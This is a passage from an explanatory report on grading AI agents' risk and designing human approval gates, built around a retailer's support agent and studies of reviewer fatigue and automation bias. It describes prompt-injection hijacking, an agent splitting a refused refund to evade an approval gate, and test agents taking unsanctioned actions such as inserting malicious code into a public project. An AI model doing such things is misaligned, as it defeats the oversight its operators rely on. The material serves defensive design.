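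Customer support isn't on the list, so the retailer's agent would fall outside Article 14 even though a hijacker could use it to steal accounts. If the retailer used the same model to shortlist job applicants, the article would apply, although the retailer can revise a shortlist in minutes. The Act treats the two uses differently because it protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't rank threats to a company's own money, so the retailer shouldn't use it as a substitute for its own security grading.

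The Act also takes some account of the tasks a system performs. A system with a listed purpose can fall outside the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural task or something similar and doesn't profile people. But once a system is high-risk, the grade covers everything it does. For the support agent, a single grade would be a crude way to decide on approvals. Employees would have to approve all 5,000 daily actions, most of them lookups, or none, in which case the 20 permission changes would go through without review.

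### Actions: permission rules in coding agents

Grading actions solves this problem, since an employee can approve the permission changes while the lookups continue. It also bases the decision on something ordinary software can detect, such as a request to pay a refund, even though the software may not be able to determine why the model made the request.

Coding agents already use action tiers every day. These agents write and run software on a programmer's computer, where one command lists the files in a folder and another deletes them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has rules that allow an action, ask the user or deny it. It checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules. In its default mode, it reads files in the project freely but asks before editing them or running most commands. The user can change how often it asks:

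- Plan mode lets the agent read and propose changes without making them.
- The mode for accepting edits stops the questions about file changes.
- Auto mode has a second model check actions in place of most prompts.
- The bypass mode skips the prompts, and Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment.

Codex combines a sandbox, a walled-off area in which the agent works, with a policy on when the agent must ask for approval. The sandbox can make everything read-only, let the agent write inside the project folder, or be turned off. In the usual setup, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the folder without asking, but asks before it changes anything elsewhere or uses the network. Users can also write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for commands that begin with particular words. The auto-review option sends approval requests to a second model instead of the user.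 In both products, a check by a second model is an enhanced control and shouldn't count as human review.

A boundary around a folder is more reliable than a list of forbidden commands. If a rule blocks the usual command for deleting files, the agent can still write a short program that deletes them, and Anthropic warns that rules about the details of a command are fragile. The folder boundary applies whatever command the agent uses. The retailer can similarly restrict the refund tool to the signed-in customer's orders instead of trying to list every kind of dishonest refund request.

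Coding agents have advantages that the support agent lacks. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, and the person who approves the change is usually the one who asked for the work. The retailer can't restore a customer's privacy, and its agent takes requests from strangers. An "ask" rule also achieves little if users approve nearly every prompt.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

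Permission settings record what an agent may do but seldom who decided it or why. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) proposes keeping those decisions in one table. Zeltser designed the table for security teams, many of which have little guidance. He cites a 2026 survey by the training organisation SANS in which 41% of organisations used generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, while 39% used it informally with no policy.

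The matrix has a row for each workflow in which a mistake by the AI would be costly or hard to reverse. In each row, the security leader records five decisions. The retailer could write a row for refunds like this:

| Column | What it records | The retailer's entry for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How independently the AI may take each kind of action | Reads orders and pays up to $200 by itself; only proposes larger refunds |
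| Accountable person | Who answers for the AI's actions | The head of customer service |
| Gate | Where a person approves, overrides or rolls back an action | An employee approves each refund above $200 |
| Residual risk | The harm that remains possible, and what limits it | False claims below $200, within a daily cap of $30,000 |
| Reevaluation trigger | What reopens the decision, and when the row expires | A change of model or payment system, and a fixed expiry date |

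Zeltser separates an agent's authority (what it may do) from its autonomy (how independently it may do it). An agent might have authority to delete phishing emails but no autonomy, because a person approves every deletion. He adapts his five autonomy levels from those for self-driving cars. They range from a person doing all the work, through an AI that only recommends and drafts, to an AI that acts alone and has people audit it afterwards. One agent can have different levels for different actions. The phishing agent can safely read every mailbox by itself, but one wrong deletion may destroy a genuine message.

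The "gate" in the matrix covers rolling back an action afterwards as well as approving it beforehand, so a completed Gate column doesn't necessarily mean that anyone approves anything in advance. If the retailer means "before payment", it should write that in the column. As Zeltser points out, each row also needs enforcement, through the software's permission settings or through a manual check where the software falls short.

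The matrix is a good record, and its columns also work outside security, for example for an agent that pays invoices. The rule for choosing rows is weaker. The retailer might leave out customer lookups because a single one uses few resources and seems harmless, but thousands of them could extract the whole customer database. Separate rows can also hide a danger that arises when one workflow feeds another.

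### Sorting the support agent's actions

The retailer can sort its agent's five actions with four questions. Can the retailer undo the action? How many people or how much money can one action affect? How sensitive is the data? What could hostile text in a customer's message make the agent choose? The last question is more useful than asking whether the agent reads untrusted text, because this agent reads a stranger's message before almost everything it does. The answers below describe inherent risk.

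| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Blast radius of one action | Data sensitivity | What hostile text could choose | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a record | Not once the details get out | One customer | Medium | Whose record to open | Enhanced |
| Send a reply | It can correct a mistake but not a leak | Usually one recipient | Up to that of anything the agent has read | The wording and the recipient | Enhanced |
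| Refund $200 or less | Sometimes, with effort | Up to $200 | Low | The order, the amount and the excuse | Enhanced |
| Refund more than $200 | Sometimes, with effort | A larger sum | Low | The order, the amount and the excuse | Human review |
| Change account permissions | It can restore the account but not the owner's privacy | One account and everything in it | High | The new owner | Human review |

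Lookups belong in the enhanced tier because having an employee review each one would add little. A single lookup rarely looks suspicious. The danger is opening the wrong customer's record or too many records, and the per-conversation permission and hourly limit already guard against both.

Most replies can stay in the enhanced tier too, provided that software restricts the recipient to the address on file. But a reply that accepts legal responsibility for an injury could cost far more than any refund. The retailer can have software send injury complaints to an employee as soon as the customer selects "injury" on the complaint form. This will miss complaints filed under the wrong category, though a filter that reads the agent's draft may catch some of them.

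Small and large refunds differ only in the amount, so the $200 threshold should depend on how much the retailer is willing to lose without human review and how many hours of review it will pay for. At $100, employees would catch more false claims but spend more time on honest ones. The case for reviewing every permission change is clearer. An attacker can use hostile text to specify the new owner, a thief can read the whole order history before anyone notices, and there are only 20 changes a day, few enough for employees to check them all.

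None of the five actions stays in the baseline tier. An agent that only read out opening hours from a fixed page could stay there, because hostile text could change almost nothing about what the agent does.

In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) advise small and medium-sized companies to use a similar division when connecting agents to their systems. A "read-first" agent searches and drafts but changes nothing, a "prepare-and-approve" agent prepares records or bookings for a person to confirm, and a "standard-case" agent completes narrowly defined cases alone and escalates every deviation. The support agent works in the first way for lookups, the second for large refunds and the third for small refunds. Koch and Wellbrock consider autonomous high-value payments and legal commitments unsuitable as a starting point, which fits the placements above. Their paper draws on other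 people's surveys and includes no field study of its own, so it supports the table's judgements but does not test them.

### Small refunds that add up

A table of single actions doesn't account for the combined effect of several. If an employee has refused a $900 refund, a record of the refusal stops the agent from paying it in small pieces, but nothing stops an agent that splits the refund from the start. A cumulative limit closes this gap. Software outside the model adds each new refund to a running total before paying it. If the total passes $200, the request goes to an employee, however small the latest refund is.

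The retailer needs to total refunds by order and by payment card as well as by day. A total for each order stops the agent from splitting one large refund into pieces, and a total for each card catches a customer who makes small claims on many orders. The daily cap of $30,000, which covers all customers together, is not enough on its own. If the 150 small refunds on an ordinary day average $60, honest customers use $9,000 of the cap, and an attacker could take the other $21,000 in 105 refunds of $200. With a limit of $200 per card, he would need 105 different cards, each with a matching purchase.

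A badly built limit can fail when requests come close together. If totals restart at midnight, a customer can claim $200 at 11:59 p.m. and another $200 two minutes later, so a rolling period of, say, 30 days is safer. Two simultaneous requests for $150 refunds on the same order may also both pass, because the software checks each one while the total is still zero. The software should add each approved refund to the running total before it checks the next request, and subtract it if the payment fails.

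These limits also catch honest people, such as a customer who returns three $90 jackets in one month. If one small refund in 20 triggers a limit, employees have about eight more cases to review a day, or 40 minutes of work at five minutes each. The extra work seems justified because the limits close an easy way around the approval gate.

### Harmless steps that leak data

Suppose a customer says she is collecting a parcel for a neighbour and asks where it is. The agent is allowed to look up the neighbour's order and to reply to the customer, but by doing both it gives a stranger the neighbour's address. An approval gate on either step might not help, because an employee who saw only the lookup or only the reply could easily find it reasonable.

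To catch such a leak, software has to track earlier steps in the conversation. It can label the conversation with the records the agent has opened and check those labels before the agent sends anything. Security engineers call this taint tracking. It works better than searching the reply for private details, because a model can describe an address without repeating it, such as "the flat above the bakery". The label still shows that the agent opened the neighbour's record, so the software can hold the reply for an employee to review.

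A stricter rule would require approval for every action after the agent has read untrusted text. This could work for an agent that reads an outside email once a week. The support agent starts every conversation with a stranger's message, so the rule would send practically all of its work to employees. It takes less work to break the chain at the first step, with the baseline limit on which record a conversation can open. The retailer can then refer the occasional request from a neighbour or gift recipient to an employee.

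### Work handed to a second agent

The retailer might later add a billing agent that pays suppliers up to $5,000 without approval. If the support agent can ask the billing agent to pay a customer, and the billing agent applies its own limit, a hostile complaint can now trigger a payment of up to $5,000 without either agent breaking a rule.

Song's rule against this is that delegation cannot expand privilege. A second agent may take an action only if the first agent may take it and the person who made the original request has authority to ask for it. The control software determines these permissions at each handover instead of relying on what the first agent reports. In the example, the billing agent can pay up to $5,000, the support agent can pay up to $200, and the customer can ask for money only on her own orders. The billing agent may therefore refund up to $200 on one of her orders. Anything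 larger goes to the same approval gate as before.

Budgets need the same treatment. If the support agent splits a busy day's work among ten helpers and each gets the full daily cap of $30,000, the retailer has raised its cap to $300,000. Song's handover record therefore includes limits for the whole tree of agents, including how many times they may pass a task on. It also includes a code identifying each request, so a second attempt after a timeout doesn't pay the customer again.

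Information can also change as it moves between agents. The support agent may report that "the machine arrived broken" when its only evidence is the customer's claim. Song requires each handover to keep verified facts separate from unverified claims, and forbids the next agent from treating a claim as fact without evidence of its own. An employee reviewing the refund needs this separation as much as the billing agent does, because she may otherwise approve a refund based on a lie that two agents appear to have confirmed.

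A simple rule is to give a group of agents the tier of its highest member, because hostile text can enter through the least protected agent and travel to the most powerful one. For example, if the agent that checks the retailer's web pages for broken links writes its findings into a memory that the support agent reads, hostile text in a customer review could reach the refund tool, even though the link-checking agent looks harmless on its own.

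Giving a group of agents the tier of its highest-tier member can still set the tier too low. One agent might be able to read every customer record but not send anything, while another can email anyone but has no private data. Each might belong in the middle tier. Once they exchange messages, they can email out the customer database, and that ability belongs in the top tier. The retailer should treat the highest member's tier as a minimum, then grade the group again as if it were one agent with all its members' tools.

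The rule can also be stricter than necessary. If the link checker can pass on only a page number and an error code, and ordinary software checks their format, it cannot pass on a hostile instruction and can keep its own tier. The retailer should group agents that share free text, memory or credentials, and leave out those that exchange only fixed fields.

### Combining system and action tiers

The retailer needs both system and action tiers. The system's tier should determine the safeguards for the whole agent: who is responsible for it, how often outsiders test it, how closely software monitors it, and how much the agent can spend or read in a day. The action's tier should determine whether a particular request goes through, waits for a person to review it, or is blocked.

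The support agent belongs in a high system tier because it can access money and accounts. It therefore gets independent testing, monitoring and cumulative limits, which also cover lookups. Employees approve the 30 large refunds, the 20 permission changes and any actions that trigger a cumulative limit, but the system's high tier doesn't require them to approve every lookup.

When the two tiers conflict, the stricter requirement should apply. Suppose the retailer builds a recruitment agent and decides that placing one applicant on a shortlist is a minor, reversible action. From December 2027, Article 14 will still rightly require human oversight of the system, since bias may appear only across many shortlists. A dangerous action should also get strict controls even if the system is low-risk. If a developer gives the link checker a tool for deleting web pages, each deletion needs its own grade,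 and the retailer also has to regrade the link checker, because its low tier was assigned before it could delete pages.

Someone will eventually connect a tool whose actions aren't in the action table. The software should block any unlisted action until the accountable person has given it a tier. If unlisted actions were allowed by default, the newest tools, which the retailer understands least, would have the fewest controls.

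## How well human review works

The tiers send 50 of the support agent's 5,000 daily actions to an employee for approval, on the assumption that the employee will stop the harmful ones. Researchers can test this assumption by mixing harmful requests in with ordinary ones and measuring the share of harmful requests that reviewers refuse, called the detection rate. They also have to count the harmless requests that reviewers refuse, because a reviewer who refused everything would have a perfect detection rate but would also block every action the retailer needs.

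### Experiments on approving an agent's actions

In the largest controlled experiment, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The detection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

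The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake wouldn't have harmed them, and programmers protecting their own files may do better. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it supported the company's decision to replace most prompts with automatic checks by a second model. That commercial interest is a good reason for someone independent to repeat the study, but it doesn't explain why 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command.

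Ganglani (2026), in *HITL Approval Patterns for AI Agent Tool Calls*, gives a more favorable figure, writing that people miss about a third of risky commands. The figure comes from scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, which analyzes more than 40,000 games and 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, such as opening a file of stored passwords. They did worst on a command that ran a script with a familiar name; 64.7% of players approved it even though the game displayed the script's suspicious contents just above the prompt.

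The players probably did better than Anthropic's testers because they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. Each tester met one dangerous command and had no reason to expect it. The retailer's reviewers would be more like the testers, since most refund requests are honest. Vigilance also led some players to block many safe commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

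Similar problems arise outside programming. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

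Part of that shortfall comes from one action, the assistant's offer to phone the airport to confirm a flight. 30 of 34 participants allowed the call, perhaps because they thought it was helpful. They blocked the other six actions about 68% of the time. A reviewer may therefore approve something the retailer considers harmful because she disagrees that it is harmful. The retailer can reduce this problem by telling its reviewers what to refuse.

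Some errors are hard for reviewers to notice. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed. They readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident, so the retailer can't judge its reviewers by how sure they feel. A fraudulent refund is usually a hidden defect, because the request looks like all the others. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), only 8.6% of the 303 participants noticed that an attacker had compromised the agent they were working with.

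### Approval habits in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 93% in the earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking by reflex. The percentage alone can't show this, because most commands are harmless. If one in 50 of the retailer's requests were fraudulent, a perfect reviewer would still approve 98% of them.

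Better evidence comes from how users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had approved everything automatically, so nobody had reviewed the action. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

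Experienced users rely less on approval. Anthropic studied millions of interactions and found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose from 5% to about 9%, according to jc-aiwiki. Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in. However, Anthropic cautions in the study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the product asks for approval by default, so some users may just be changing a setting they never wanted.

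The retailer's employees could stop reading the requests, even though they can't switch off the approval gate. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in public software projects, where a person reviews proposed code before it becomes part of the product. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of proposals in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while the number of comments they wrote on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months.

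The agents' code may have improved, since all four main agents received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues think habit is the more likely explanation, because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. But reviewers who find fewer faults also have less to comment on, and the study can't settle which explanation is right because it has no measure of the code's quality. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, similarly warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

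Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who approve each command by hand may be doing different work, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands.

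### Automation bias

Unlike fatigue, which builds up over many decisions, automation bias can affect a reviewer's first decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

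*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts that psychologists studied fatigue and automation bias long before AI agents existed. Between 1948 and 1950, Norman Mackworth had people watch for rare signals and found that their detection rate fell steeply within the first half hour. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested people in a flight simulation. Those with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while those without one missed 3%.

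Many of the recent experiments involved doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms while viewing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings among inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller but still large drop.

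Training doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, that group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with correct suggestions, which scored 84.9%.

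A wrong suggestion is more dangerous when it comes with evidence that seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with an AI system that cited its sources. With the AI, their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI's answer, and in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The difference is large, though it is based on only 48 cases.

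Security depends on how people respond when the AI is wrong, and an average over all decisions mostly hides this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, the experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. This result seems more reassuring because the 560 include all the cases in which the advice was right and could do no harm. The same measure makes the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study look excellent, since they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%.

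### A reviewer who stopped an attack

Human review sometimes stops a serious attack. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when some of them acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project, and a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

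AISI treats this as a narrow escape, warning that in several cases the outcome depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" and that such vigilance might not hold against a more capable agent. A detection rate also can't be calculated from a single refusal, because nobody knows how many similar proposals other maintainers have accepted. The case does show review working under favourable conditions. The maintainer had the authority to say no, and the proposal came from outside the project. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were reviewing another request from an agent whose earlier requests had been harmless.

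### The arithmetic of a narrow gate

If each review takes three minutes, one employee can review the retailer's 30 large refunds and 20 permission changes in 2.5 hours a day. Reviewing all 800 replies and 150 small refunds as well would bring the total to 1,000 reviews a day, which would take 50 hours, or full-time work for more than six people.

The larger gate could also stop fewer harmful actions. As an example with invented figures, suppose the agent proposes 100 harmful replies, refunds and permission changes over several months, and 80 of them are large refunds or permission changes. Reviewers with 50 requests a day catch 90% of the harmful ones they see, while reviewers hurrying through 1,000 a day catch 60%.

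| | Narrow gate | Full gate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviews per day | 50 | 1,000 |
| Hours per day | 2.5 | 50 |
| Harmful actions that reach a reviewer | 80 | 100 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 72 | 60 |

The narrow gate stops 12 more harmful actions with a twentieth of the work. The full gate would need a detection rate above 72% to do better. The narrow gate would also stop fewer harmful actions than the full gate if less than two-thirds of them passed through it, which could easily happen if dishonest customers adapt to the $200 threshold. If only 60 of the 100 reached a reviewer, she would stop 54. The retailer therefore needs to audit a sample of small refunds to find out how much harm bypasses the gate. It should also consider the size of the harm, since one stolen account may matter more than several false claims for $30.

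Reviewers may not be able to reach 90%. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much reviewers benefit from better information. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. Some requests looked harmless by themselves, and only the agent's earlier steps revealed the problem. For example, a file going to an approved recipient might contain data that the user had said not to send. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

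| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

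Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising the facts may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the 95% interval runs from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more, so it may have had no effect. Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory and did not register it in advance.

These rates can replace the invented ones. Reviewers with the best screen refused 75.8% of unsafe requests, so a narrow gate covering 80 of the 100 harmful actions would stop about 61. A full gate with short descriptions would stop 45. The experiment varied the information reviewers saw but not their workload, so it doesn't show that a smaller workload makes them more accurate. It does suggest that the hours the retailer saves with a narrow gate are worth spending on better evidence for reviewers.

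Better-informed reviewers also refused more legitimate requests. At the rate measured with the best screen, the retailer's reviewers would wrongly refuse about seven honest requests a day. The real number would probably be lower, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe and the retailer's reviewers would see far fewer unsafe ones. For the same reason, they might miss more of them. The retailer can soften wrong refusals by letting a reviewer ask for a photograph or phone the customer instead of deciding immediately.

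Even the narrow gate may produce too many requests for one employee to review reliably. Its 50 a day are enough to reach the point at which the detection rate of Anthropic's testers had dropped to about 5%. The testers were trying to finish some coding and the prompts interrupted them. Reviewing is the employee's job for those 2.5 hours, so she may well do better, but the retailer shouldn't assume that she will.

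### Whether security should move beyond human approval

Many security specialists have concluded that companies shouldn't rely on human approval. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its coverage of the Black Hat security conference, notes that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. A company with 1,000 agents like the retailer's would have 50,000 requests a day even if only a few kinds of action needed approval. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take more than 300 people. scalex.dev rejects human approval as an acceptable fallback and prefers to put agents in isolated environments with fewer permissions.

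In 2022, the researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, he argued that such oversight mainly produces compliance on paper and shifts the blame to the person who gave approval. The EDPS has the same concern.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defends oversight during an agent's work. Companies build agents to handle situations that nobody has listed in advance, so tests before launch can't cover everything an agent might do. Checking only the finished result can also miss errors, and by then some actions can't be undone. This is a good argument for some check before a consequential action, but it doesn't establish that a person should do the checking, which depends on whether people catch enough errors.

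Anthropic has published striking evidence against routine prompts, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that automatic checking is no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. Anthropic compared automatic checking with "an average user clicking through prompts", not with a careful specialist.

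Most of the evidence against human review concerns frequent requests with little information, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. None of these experiments measured a task like reviewing 50 large refunds and permission changes with the delivery record in view. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual prompts. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions, although users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, so both good and bad results may differ in a real workplace.

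On balance, the retailer should keep the approval gate for large refunds and permission changes and not extend it to everything else. It shouldn't count on the gate to stop most attacks until it has measured the detection rate. If the gate stopped only 13.6% of harmful requests, about 11 of the 100 harmful actions in the earlier example, the retailer would have to rely almost entirely on the automatic limits and set them with that in mind.

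### Repairs

Giving reviewers more evidence helps only if the evidence is independent and easy to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. An agent's own account of why a refund is justified could similarly make a reviewer more confident without making her more accurate, as the citations did with the physicians. Besides the independent records, her screen should show whether the retailer could get the money back, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for permission prompts.

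Asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews. For a refund claim on a broken $900 coffee machine, the employee could read the claim and the records, enter the refund she thinks is right, and then see what the agent proposed. If the two differed, she would look again. This is slower than clicking "approve", but it is practical for the retailer's 30 large refunds a day.

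Planted test cases are the most useful fix because they measure the detection rate and may also improve it. The retailer can copy the design of Anthropic's experiment by putting one fake fraudulent request a day into the queue and making sure that approving it does nothing. If reviewers catch 27 of 30 in a month, the detection rate is probably somewhere between 74% and 97%. That range is wide, but it is enough to tell a good gate from a very poor one. Placing some tests near the end of the queue would also show whether reviewers' attention is flagging.

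The tests also make bad requests more common. If real fraud reaches the gate once a month, a reviewer sees about 1,500 requests for each fraudulent one. With a daily test, she sees a bad request about once in 50. But the test requests have to resemble real fraud, or she will learn to spot only the tests. The retailer should also count honest requests that were wrongly refused, because a reviewer who fears failing a test can protect herself by refusing anything unusual.

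Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves a long run of requests, but they haven't tested either measure. Rotation is easy to arrange, and two employees reviewing 25 requests each would stay well below the 50 at which the testers did badly. But rotating among too many people would leave each with less experience, and experience gave the radiologists some protection. Auditing long runs is less promising for the retailer. If one request in 50 is bad, even a perfect reviewer has about a 36% chance of approving 50 in a row, so the retailer would often audit people who had done nothing wrong.

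Automatic screening before the human review has the best detection figures, but they vary widely with the test. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier test, the screen missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study, used deliberately ambiguous cases, and the screen missed 81.0% across 128 scenarios, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Anthropic has strengthened the screen since, but a retailer whose fraud cases are mostly ambiguous should still test a screen on its own requests before trusting it.

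Adding a human reviewer after the screen helps less than one might hope. In Anthropic's experiment, the screen blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and people blocked only six of the 116 it allowed, or about 5%. Both together would have blocked 943, or 89.6%. A reviewer with delivery records that the screen hadn't seen might add considerably more.

Forwarding only the suspicious requests isn't enough either. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model handled some actions automatically and sent ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the user's requests. Participants approved 46.1% of the seven, compared with 40.3% when they reviewed all 18 actions. The prompts described each action neutrally and didn't explain why the model had sent it. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt people's work and are easy to check. If the retailer's screen flags a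 refund, it should give the reviewer a specific reason, such as a courier's record showing that the customer refused the parcel.

The screen should reject clear fraud and pass every other large refund and permission change to an employee, along with any warning it has. It shouldn't label those requests "checked". People in the 1999 flight simulation missed far more when they had an aid that usually warned them, and an employee who believes software has already cleared a request has the same reason to stop looking.

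## When a tier should be raised or lowered

The retailer put its support agent in a high tier based on the model, tools and customers it had at the time. Any of these could change, and the tier might then no longer fit. The retailer should record the date of the grading beside the tier, along with the facts it relied on, such as the model version and the list of tools. Otherwise nobody can tell a year later whether the tier still fits the agent in use.

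### Events that reopen a tier

Liu and colleagues tell organisations to reassess an agent after any change in its capabilities, tools or deployment context. Staff will apply this advice more reliably if they have a list of specific events that require reassessment.

| Event | What may have changed | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How the agent responds to the same message | The new model obeys a fake notice that the old one ignored |
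| New tool | What the agent can do | A developer connects the gift-card system |
| New data source | Where hostile text can come from | The agent starts reading product reviews |
| New user group | Who sends requests, and for how much | Outside sellers start using the agent to settle disputes |
| Incident | Whether the controls work as expected | The agent pays a refund that an employee refused |
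| Near-miss | The same, although no harm followed | An employee stops a permission change that nobody requested |

Some of these changes can lower a tier. If the retailer removes the agent's tool for changing account permissions and gives that work to staff, the agent can do less harm and should be graded again.

The retailer may not notice every change. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the retailer should ask for a fixed version or for notice of updates. Other changes, such as a customer base that doubles over two years, are too gradual to count as events. An expiry date, like the one in each row of Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, prompts a review that can catch these.

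### Control incidents and near-misses

Staff need to know in advance what counts as an incident so that they don't argue about it while the agent keeps running. NIST, NSA and CISA published a definition in October 2026. A control incident (they call it an "SI control incident") occurs when one or more agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, and those actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. The policies may be implicit, so an operator doesn't need to have written "do not break into other people's servers". A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

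The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another organisation's computer without instructions. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

It is a control incident if the support agent splits a refused $900 refund into five small ones on its own initiative, but not if it hands over a customer's account because of the fake notice. The NSA (2026) press release is worded more loosely. It describes significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent", which could include some hijacked agents, though the guidance excludes them.

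The retailer should reopen the tier in both cases. Whether an attacker was responsible matters when it looks for the cause, but the customer has lost her account either way. NIST takes a similarly broad view in IR 8621, its report on a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It lists updating NIST's general incident response guidelines, including SP 800-61, as future work.

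Near-misses are especially useful because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm, and the approval gate already records many of them. But the retailer can't reopen the tier after every refusal. Refusing a customer's false claim is routine, while a permission change that no customer requested suggests that something is wrong with the agent. The three agencies recommend setting criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses beforehand, though they also list severity scores as an area for future work. The retailer could start by reopening the tier immediately after one unrequested permission change or five similar mistakes in refund proposals within a week.

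### Earned autonomy

Under earned autonomy, an organisation gives an agent more authority once it has built a good record. Zeltser proposes widening an AI's autonomy as it earns trust. He compares the expiry dates in his matrix with those security teams already put on policy exceptions.

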